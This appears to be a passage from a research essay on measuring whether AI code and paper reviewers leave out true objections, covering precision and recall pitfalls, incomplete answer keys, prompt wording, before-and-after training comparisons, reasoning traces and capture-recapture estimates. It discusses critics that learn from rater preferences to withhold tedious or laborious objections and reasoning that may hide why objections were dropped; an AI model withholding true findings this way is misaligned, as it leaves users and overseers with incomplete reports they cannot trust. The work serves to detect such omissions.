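| Lead human checker | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.308 |

All three models are well out of date, but the comparison still shows how little one can learn from precision alone. GPT-5's precision (first column) was nearly as high as the humans', but it missed 63% of what Wang and colleagues call problematic instances, while the senior checker missed about 1%.

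Precision was high for everyone because most of the tasks had problems. If π is the share of problematic tasks and f is the share of sound tasks wrongly flagged, then:

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + f × (1 − π))

Putting any row of the table into this equation gives a π of about 0.89, so a checker that flagged every task without reading it would have had a precision of about 0.89.

Out of 1,000 such tasks, 893 would be problematic and 107 sound. GPT-5 would flag about 330 of the problematic ones and 16 of the sound ones, while Gemini would flag about 789 and 45. Deleting 58% of Gemini's flags at random would leave about 331 correct flags and 19 incorrect ones, which is almost exactly GPT-5's result. GPT-5's more selective flagging therefore gained very little over random deletion. Deleting flags at random doesn't change precision on average, so a critic can lose most of its recall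 this way while its precision stays the same.

### True objections missing from the key

Recall and precision are only as reliable as the answer key, and most keys leave out tedious objections. The 174 bugs used by Pereira and colleagues were all troublesome enough for somebody to report and repair, and more than 92% are of medium or high severity. *CR-Bench* excludes style because teams disagree about it and cheaper automatic tools can check it. That is sensible for a test of bug-finding, but it means a reviewer could stop mentioning vague names and misspelt comments without losing any recall.

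Other keys consist of objections that human reviewers raised. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract defects from reviewers' comments on pull requests that went through several rounds of revision, and developers checked the results. The key records the severity of each defect, and the AI reviewers tested were significantly more likely to miss less noticeable ones. But the key omits any nit that the human reviewer noticed but didn't mention. The researchers also ran the extraction three times and discarded any task where the runs disagreed. This makes the remaining entries more reliable, but it probably removes some borderline objections, which a critic would find hardest to judge.

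AI reviewers can score very low against keys of this kind. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project. They collected 1,962 concerns from reviews of these files and ran three AI reviewers on the same changes: Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. Human reviewers often asked whether an instruction was correct, complete or needed, while AI reviewers commented more on structure.

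These are real omissions, since two people had checked each concern and discarded the few that were false. But we don't know how many of the concerns a second human reviewer would have raised independently. The reviewers in Godlee and her colleagues' study typically mentioned two weaknesses out of eight, so the number could be fairly low. A reviewer can also raise many true objections that aren't on the first reviewer's list, and recall against that list gives no credit for them.

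A short key distorts precision more than recall. Suppose an AI reviewer makes ten comments on a program. One matches the only fault in the key, six are correct but not in the key, and three are false alarms. Measured precision is 1/10, but true precision is 7/10. The next table shows what happens if developers try to improve the reviewer by making it drop some of the comments.

| Comments dropped | Comments left | Measured precision | Real precision |
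|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1/10 = 10% | 7/10 = 70% |
| The three false alarms | 7 | 1/7 = 14% | 7/7 = 100% |
| The six true but unlisted objections | 4 | 1/4 = 25% | 1/4 = 25% |

Measured recall is 100% in every row. If the developers relied on these measurements, they would choose the last version, which suppressed six true objections and kept every false alarm. If they used the score as a reward in training, the critic would learn to do the same.

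The same doubt applies to the 7.2% precision of Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues may be right to attribute it to shallow analysis and many low-confidence comments, but 5,545 of its comments matched nothing in the key, and an unmatched comment can still be true. If a fifth of them were true, the real precision would be about 26%. Their key is much fuller than one with a single bug per pull request, but even 80 engineers won't have listed every true remark about 200 pull requests.

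Pereira and colleagues' usefulness rate is a partial remedy, because a judge can credit a comment that isn't in the key. In the example, the rate would be 70% if the judge accepted all six unlisted objections, but the judge might reject some. The first version of the benchmark counted "insignificant" comments as noise, along with incorrect ones, so a correct but minor comment could still count as a false alarm. The usefulness rate also doesn't measure omissions, because it is a share of the comments made. A critic that dropped half of its useful comments and half of the others would keep the same rate.

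### What an adequate key would contain

To find out whether critics leave out tedious objections, researchers would need a key that includes them. Several experts would have to go through each piece of work independently and write down everything they could truthfully object to, with instructions not to skip anything for being petty. They would then combine their lists. A standard estimate from ecology, where researchers use it to count animals, gives an idea of how much is still missing. If one expert lists 12 faults, another lists 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

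12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The combined list has 16 faults, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the experts work independently and that all faults are equally easy to spot. Both experts will tend to find the obvious faults, so the true total is probably higher.

Even a careful list will be incomplete, so experts should also check any unlisted comment a critic makes, add it to the list if it is true, and rescore every critic against the longer list. The method used by Yang, He and Zhou would suit this work. Their judges looked at whether the author later changed the text, how people replied, and whether the claim was factually correct. The last test matters most for tedious objections, because authors may well have ignored them.

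Each fault in the key also needs two labels, one for severity and one for the effort of checking and fixing it. Without the effort label, a serious fault that takes a day to repair would look the same as one that takes a minute, and researchers couldn't tell whether a critic had dropped objections because they were minor or because they would take a lot of work to address. Experts disagree about severity, so it would be better to keep their individual ratings than to force a single rating.

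A test also needs enough faults at each severity level. Only about 13 of Pereira and colleagues' 174 bugs are low severity. If a critic found 30% of them, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points either way, too wide to detect anything but a drastic change after training. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 80 faults per level.

Planting minor faults is an easier way to get such numbers, because nobody has to argue about whether an objection to a planted fault is true. Schroter and colleagues put five minor errors in every paper alongside the nine major ones, and researchers could do the same with code by misspelling a word in a comment, giving a variable a misleading name or leaving a number unexplained. They could also vary how tedious the same fault is to fix, for instance by giving a function a misleading name that appears in two places in one program and in two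 hundred in another. If a critic objected to the name less often in the second program, the extra work would be a likely reason, provided that the name was just as easy to notice.

Planted faults are a biased sample, because people plant only what they can think of. CriticGPT's contractors were also asked for bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss, which makes their bugs unrepresentative of the ones programmers make. A good test would include both planted and natural faults and report recall for each separately. If a critic caught nearly all the planted misspellings but few of the natural nits that experts had listed, its high score on the planted ones would be no reason to assume that passages it didn't criticize were free of other faults.

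## Telling a withheld objection from an unnoticed one

Even a complete answer key shows only that a critic left a fault out. The critic may not have examined that part of the work, or may have examined it and seen nothing wrong. The reviews of instruction files collected by Yang and colleagues contain likely examples of both. Of Codex's 446 reviews, 141 were shorter than 600 characters and dismissed the change in a sentence. OpenCode praised the folder structure described in one file, which the human reviewer had found to be wrong, so it probably misjudged the fault rather than withheld an objection.

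Low recall is therefore weak evidence of suppression. Several tests can narrow down the cause, although each relies on an assumption that may fail.

### Asking for everything

The simplest test is to have a critic review the same work twice, instructed first to report only critical issues and then to report everything. If true objections appear only in the second critique, the critic was capable of raising them. Trębacz and colleagues varied their reviewer's instructions this way, plotted precision against recall, and found a trade-off between catching real bugs and avoiding spurious comments.

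Suppose experts know of 20 true objections to a program, 4 severe and 16 minor. With its default instruction, a critic raises 3 of the severe ones and 5 of the minor ones, so it omits 12 of 20, or 60%. That figure treats a security hole and a misspelling alike. A severity-weighted omission rate divides the total weight of the omitted objections by the total weight of all true objections. If a severe objection weighs as much as ten minor ones, the result is:

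(1 × 10 + 11 × 1) / (4 × 10 + 16 × 1) = 21/56 = 37.5%

| Critique | Severe objections raised | Minor objections raised | Omitted by count | Omitted by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | 3 of 4 | 5 of 16 | 60% | 37.5% |
| Instruction to report everything | 4 of 4 | 13 of 16 | 15% | 5.4% |
| Another critic that raises only minor objections | 0 of 4 | 8 of 16 | 60% | 85.7% |

The weights are a matter of judgement. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers, weights critical findings at 4, high-severity ones at 2, medium ones at 1 and low ones at 0.5. A critical fault then counts eight times as much as a low one, and the default critique's rate would be 39.6%. The choice of weights can change which critic looks better. A critic that omitted only two severe objections would score 35.7% at a weight of ten, slightly better than the default critique.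 At a weight of twelve it would score 37.5%, worse than the default critique's 35.9%. Researchers should publish the omission rate for each severity level next to any weighted total.

Asking for every objection also encourages false ones, so experts have to check the extras. They should review the objections from both critiques shuffled together, without knowing which instruction produced each one. Otherwise they may judge the extras more harshly because they expect padding.

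In the example, the fuller instruction recovered 9 of the 12 omissions. The critic may not have withheld all nine, because an instruction to report everything may also make it search for longer and notice some objections only the second time. It may also have noticed the other three and still been holding them back.

One way to control for this is to let the critic investigate the work once, copy its session, and then ask one copy for critical issues and the other for all issues. Both copies share the same search, so a difference between their critiques comes from what each selected for the report or from chance, which repeated runs can average out. This method would not detect whether, in ordinary use, a critic that reads the instruction first doesn't look for minor issues.

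Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, describes the behaviour this test is meant to find. A prompt such as "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick" may lead the model to investigate just as thoroughly and identify the bugs, but not report those it considers too minor. Measured recall can then fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. Anthropic recommends asking for every issue, with a confidence level and an estimated severity, and filtering them later. The guide gives no figures and says only that the model "might" behave this way. It also describes the model following an instruction, which the user can change, rather than a habit that persists whatever the user asks for. But it offers one possible reason for the drop in comments that Li and colleagues recorded between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

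Flores and Vijay (2026), writing for CodeRabbit, compared Opus 4.8 with the company's existing mix of models on 100 open-source pull requests. Critical findings fell from 35 with the mix to 29 with Opus 4.8. Their working explanation, which Anthropic also gives, is that the model takes conservative prompts literally. The rest of their results fit this explanation poorly. Major findings fell from 119 to 81, but minor findings and nitpicks both roughly doubled, and a model that was withholding everything below a high bar should have cut the nitpicks first. Opus 4.8 may instead have graded some of the same faults as less severe. Running it with and without the conservative wording would have tested the explanation directly.

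A prompt can also discourage objections by implying how many there are. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes older tests in which AI auditors seldom reported both of two true defects, but the prompts in those tests contained cues about quantity. The researchers built 100 sets of three matched tasks, with no defect, one defect and two defects, and told the auditors that there might be "zero, one, or multiple defects". This design is useful for studying omission because a critic that reports a fault when it is alone, but not when a second fault is present, can evidently detect the first one. The critic may have stopped searching early or decided one objection was enough.

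### Comparing a critic before and after training

To show that preference training caused an omission, researchers need to compare versions of the same critic saved just before and just after that training. They also need to control for the number of comments, because McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a bug. A critic that has learned to write less will therefore tend to catch fewer faults of every kind.

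The figures below are invented. The critic wrote about twelve comments per program before training and about five afterwards. For the last two columns, each version of the critic ranked its objections, and researchers kept only the top five.

| Type of fault | Recall before, any length | Recall after, any length | Recall before, top five | Recall after, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and quick to check | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
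| Severe and laborious to check | 60% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Minor | 50% | 10% | 12% | 10% |

After training, recall of minor faults falls steeply, but almost entirely because the critic writes fewer comments, since the untrained version also puts few minor faults in its top five. Recall of faults that are laborious to check halves even when the critiques are the same length. Training has therefore changed which serious faults the critic reports, and the raters who supplied the preferences may have disliked checking the laborious ones. Researchers should publish recall at both full length and equal length, because the equal-length comparison doesn't show the loss of minor objections that a user would experience.

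A single measurement after training can't replace this comparison. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for reviewers of scientific papers, human reviewers identified 31.1% of critical flaws and 25.3% of minor ones. An AI system called Reviewer2 identified 64.4% and 47.0%. Both found a larger share of the critical flaws than of the minor ones, so a critic with the same gap hasn't necessarily learned to leave out minor flaws.

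Even a clear drop after training doesn't show whether the critic is withholding objections or has become worse at finding them. Some omissions are plainly due to inability. *CR-Bench* reports that all four of its agents had zero recall for memory faults, and notes that finding these generally requires a record of the program running, which a reviewer reading the code doesn't have.

### Pressing for more objections

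If a critic can still find the faults it leaves out, forcing it to write more comments may reveal them. Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes a critic begin further comments, recovered much of the coverage that CriticGPT had lacked. A fair comparison would give the unforced critic the same 28 attempts, pool the true objections from all of them, and check what forcing added to that pool.

Asking again can be unproductive. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review produced 62% more false positives and no gain in recall. Song no longer relies on that work's conclusions, but the result suggests that a critic under pressure may invent faults.

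*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examined 111 reports by an AI reviewer on specifications and other documents. The reviewer rechecked a document 30 times after a report with no blocking findings (faults that had to be fixed before work could continue), and 6 of these rechecks produced blocking findings. The documents had changed in between, so these findings may have concerned new faults. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking again about unchanged work. The reviewer also returned a completely clean report only five times, although its instructions described that as the usual result, so some reviewers apparently find something whenever they are asked.

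A more pointed test is to ask about one fault: "Does `n_lists` return separate lists?" The question itself suggests that something is wrong, so researchers should also ask it about matched programs without the fault. Suppose a critic omitted the shared list from its reviews of 100 faulty programs. Asked directly, it confirms the fault in 70 of them, but it also reports the fault in 20 of 100 sound programs. If it really recognises the fault in a share k of the faulty programs and guesses at the same 20% rate in the rest, then:

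k + (1 − k) × 0.20 = 0.70, so k = 0.625

The critic can recognise about 62 of the 100 faults it omitted, but recognising a fault after a hint is easier than finding it unaided. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect by asking models to find the first error in flawed solutions to hard science questions. The best model succeeded 69.1% of the time, while o3, when also given the correct solution, matched the experts' answer 78.5% of the time. The extra errors o3 found with help were probably ones it would otherwise have missed, not withheld. The 62 is therefore closer to an upper bound on the number of faults the critic withheld than to an estimate of that number.

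### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include objections that the critique leaves out. Suppose a critic's reasoning about `n_lists` includes "the comment misspells 'empty', but that isn't worth raising". If the critique doesn't mention the misspelling, the reasoning is direct evidence of suppression. If the critic had instead suspected a crash when n is zero and ruled it out by working through the code, leaving it out would be good reviewing. Researchers would have to sort dropped objections by the reason each was dropped, and some reasoning traces won't include a reason.

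A fault's absence from the reasoning is much harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its recent models decide when and how much to reason, and generally answer easier queries directly. The nits of most interest here, such as misspellings, are easy to catch, so they may be the least likely to appear in a trace. The model may also register a fault without writing it down, or reject an objection in its reasoning without giving the real reason. A critic could also learn from training to stop mentioning nits in its reasoning, for instance if shorter reasoning earned more reward.

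*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for teams of AI agents. For runs in which the agents missed all four planted defects, it prints the answer key, the final report and probes of the agents' internal state side by side, so that readers can judge how they relate. The researchers also tried to measure how often the behaviour in these runs occurred, first with a language model as judge, using three prompts, and then with a keyword search. They still presented whole runs to show what the rates could not capture.

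### The gap between detecting and stating flaws

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without producing a critique that explains why. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained language models both to summarise some aspect of a text and to find flaws in such summaries. Their method works as follows:

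1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
3. Separately, the model writes a critique of each answer. People judge whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe valid criticism.
4. People rate the answers kept in steps 2 and 3.

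The gap is the quality of the answers chosen by detection minus the quality of those chosen by critique. If the answers chosen by detection (step 2) beat an ordinary answer 66% of the time and those chosen by critique (step 3) beat it 61% of the time, the gap is 5 percentage points. A positive gap suggests that the model has information about flaws that its critiques don't convey.

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for a logic puzzle, but a negative one for addition and reading comprehension. The gap for summaries was about the same in small and large models. These models learned to critique by imitating people, without reinforcement learning, so suppression learned from a reward can't explain the gap. A positive gap in a trained critic is therefore weak evidence of learned suppression unless the gap grew during training.

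The gap can also be too large or too small. A model might detect a careless contractor's writing style and predict that the summary is flawed without identifying a specific flaw, which inflates the gap. It might also offer a low-confidence critique and get credit when a person confirms it, which shrinks the gap. Some flaws may also be hard to put into words, so a critic may leave them out because it can't express them rather than because it is suppressing an objection.

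McAleese and colleagues tried to apply the idea to CriticGPT. They trained separate models, called discriminators, to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. The method requires a discriminator to detect at least the bugs that the critic can detect, and theirs did not. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The discriminators' scores were also poor predictors of how well the critics would do. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training discriminators was not enough to extract the model's knowledge, and left the gap to future work.

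The discriminators were trained separately on a large amount of extra good and bad code, so they may have relied on different clues than the critic did. Asking the critic itself for the probability that the code is faulty would be closer to the method of Saunders and colleagues, whose models learned both tasks together.

Recchia and colleagues tested the two abilities on newer models, though these are now well out of date. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at judging whether solutions to the science questions were correct, but worse at naming the error. GPT-4o may have detected errors it couldn't describe. It could also have reached some correct verdicts by luck or for bad reasons, since random guessing would get about half the verdicts right without identifying any errors.

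### Estimating the faults that every critic omitted

All these tests except the last depend on knowing which objections are true. Software engineers can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how many natural faults an inspection left behind. In one example, two experts listed 12 and 10 faults, with 6 in common. The second expert found half of the first one's faults, and the method assumes that this expert found half of all the faults too, which gives a total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The experts listed 16 different faults between them, so there were about 4 that neither had listed.

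The formula fails if the critics share nothing, because it then divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026) met this problem with two reviewers who found 0 and 12 faults, and used a corrected version:

(0 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 12

When one reviewer finds nothing, this version avoids the division by zero but always returns the other reviewer's count, whatever the true total. An estimate of 12 therefore isn't evidence that the second reviewer found everything.

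Shared habits are a worse problem for AI critics. Suppose the program has 30 faults, and both critics have learned never to mention 10 of them because raters found such objections tedious. On the other 20 they work independently and find 12 and 10, with 6 in common. The estimate is still 20, which implies 4 unreported faults when there are 14. Adding more critics with the same training would not reveal the 10 faults they have learned not to mention.

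The error is similar if training makes some objections merely less likely. Let N be the true number of faults, a and b the average chances that the first and second critic report a fault, and c the covariance between those chances, which is positive when the faults one critic tends to report are also the ones the other tends to report. The estimate will then be about:

N × ab / (ab + c)

The estimate equals N if c is zero and is too low if c is positive. In the example, a = 0.4, b = 1/3 and c = 1/15, so the estimate is two-thirds of 30, or 20.

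Song's experiment shows how far off a capture-recapture estimate can be. It used 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors. Two critics, built on models from different developers, reported 56 and 64 of the errors, with 35 in common. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. Together the critics reported 85, so the estimate implies about 17 unreported errors, but there were 65. Not all of this gap is due to similar training, because some errors are harder for any critic to find. But two reviews by the same model overlapped more (52.2%) than reviews by different models (37% to 46%), so using one model twice would lower the estimate further.

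Human experts might make better partners for an AI critic. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models tended to name the same limitations of cancer studies as one another, while experts generally named different ones. But researchers would have to make sure the experts wrote their own reviews. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become more alike in content, including reviews that an AI-text detector did not flag.

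Other estimates don't compare critics, but they can also miss tedious faults. *PROBE* (2026) starts from 2,457 known bugs in 20 software projects and uses the rate at which people fixed them to predict that they will fix 5,200 to 5,900 within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. These totals leave out any fault that nobody fixes, such as a vague name. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) gives a deliberately high estimate of the chance that the next encounter involves an unknown bug. It divides the number of bugs that users have met exactly once by the total number of encounters. If critics took the place of users, the estimate would not account for a fault that every critic had learned to ignore, because none of them would report it.

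### A study that combines the tests

A developer could run most of these tests on one critic, using code with both planted and natural faults and an answer key that gives the severity of each fault and the effort of dealing with it:

1. Save the critic immediately before and after preference training.
2. Have both versions review every program with the default instruction and with an instruction to report everything. Allow the same amount of reasoning each time, and repeat each review several times.
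3. Have experts check unlisted objections blind and add the true ones to the key. Then calculate recall by type of fault, at free length and at equal comment counts.
4. For each fault a version omitted, ask a fresh copy of that version about it directly. Put the same question about a matched program without the fault.
5. Search the reasoning for objections that the critic considered and dropped, and record any reason it gave.
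6. Add reviews by human experts, and check whether they raise kinds of fault that neither version mentions.

Testing both versions under both instructions deals with much of the uncertainty about extra searching. Suppose that recall of minor faults has these invented values:

| Version | Default instruction | Report everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
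| After training | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The fuller instruction adds 10 points even before training, perhaps because the critic searches harder. If it prompts the same extra searching after training, the other 25 points are objections that the trained critic can find but leaves out by default. The remaining loss, from 60% to 55%, could mean that the critic has become less able to find objections or that it withholds some even when asked for everything. The follow-up questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

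| Result for a type of fault that the critic reported before training | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| It now reports the fault only when asked for everything | The critic withholds it by default |
| It reports the fault only when asked about it specifically | The critic has stopped looking for it, or withholds it more stubbornly |
| It doesn't recognise the fault even when asked | The critic has lost the ability to detect it |

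Only the developer has the version of the critic from before preference training. Outsiders can run the other tests on the finished critic and might show that it withholds true objections, but they couldn't tell whether it learned this from raters' preferences or from another part of its training.
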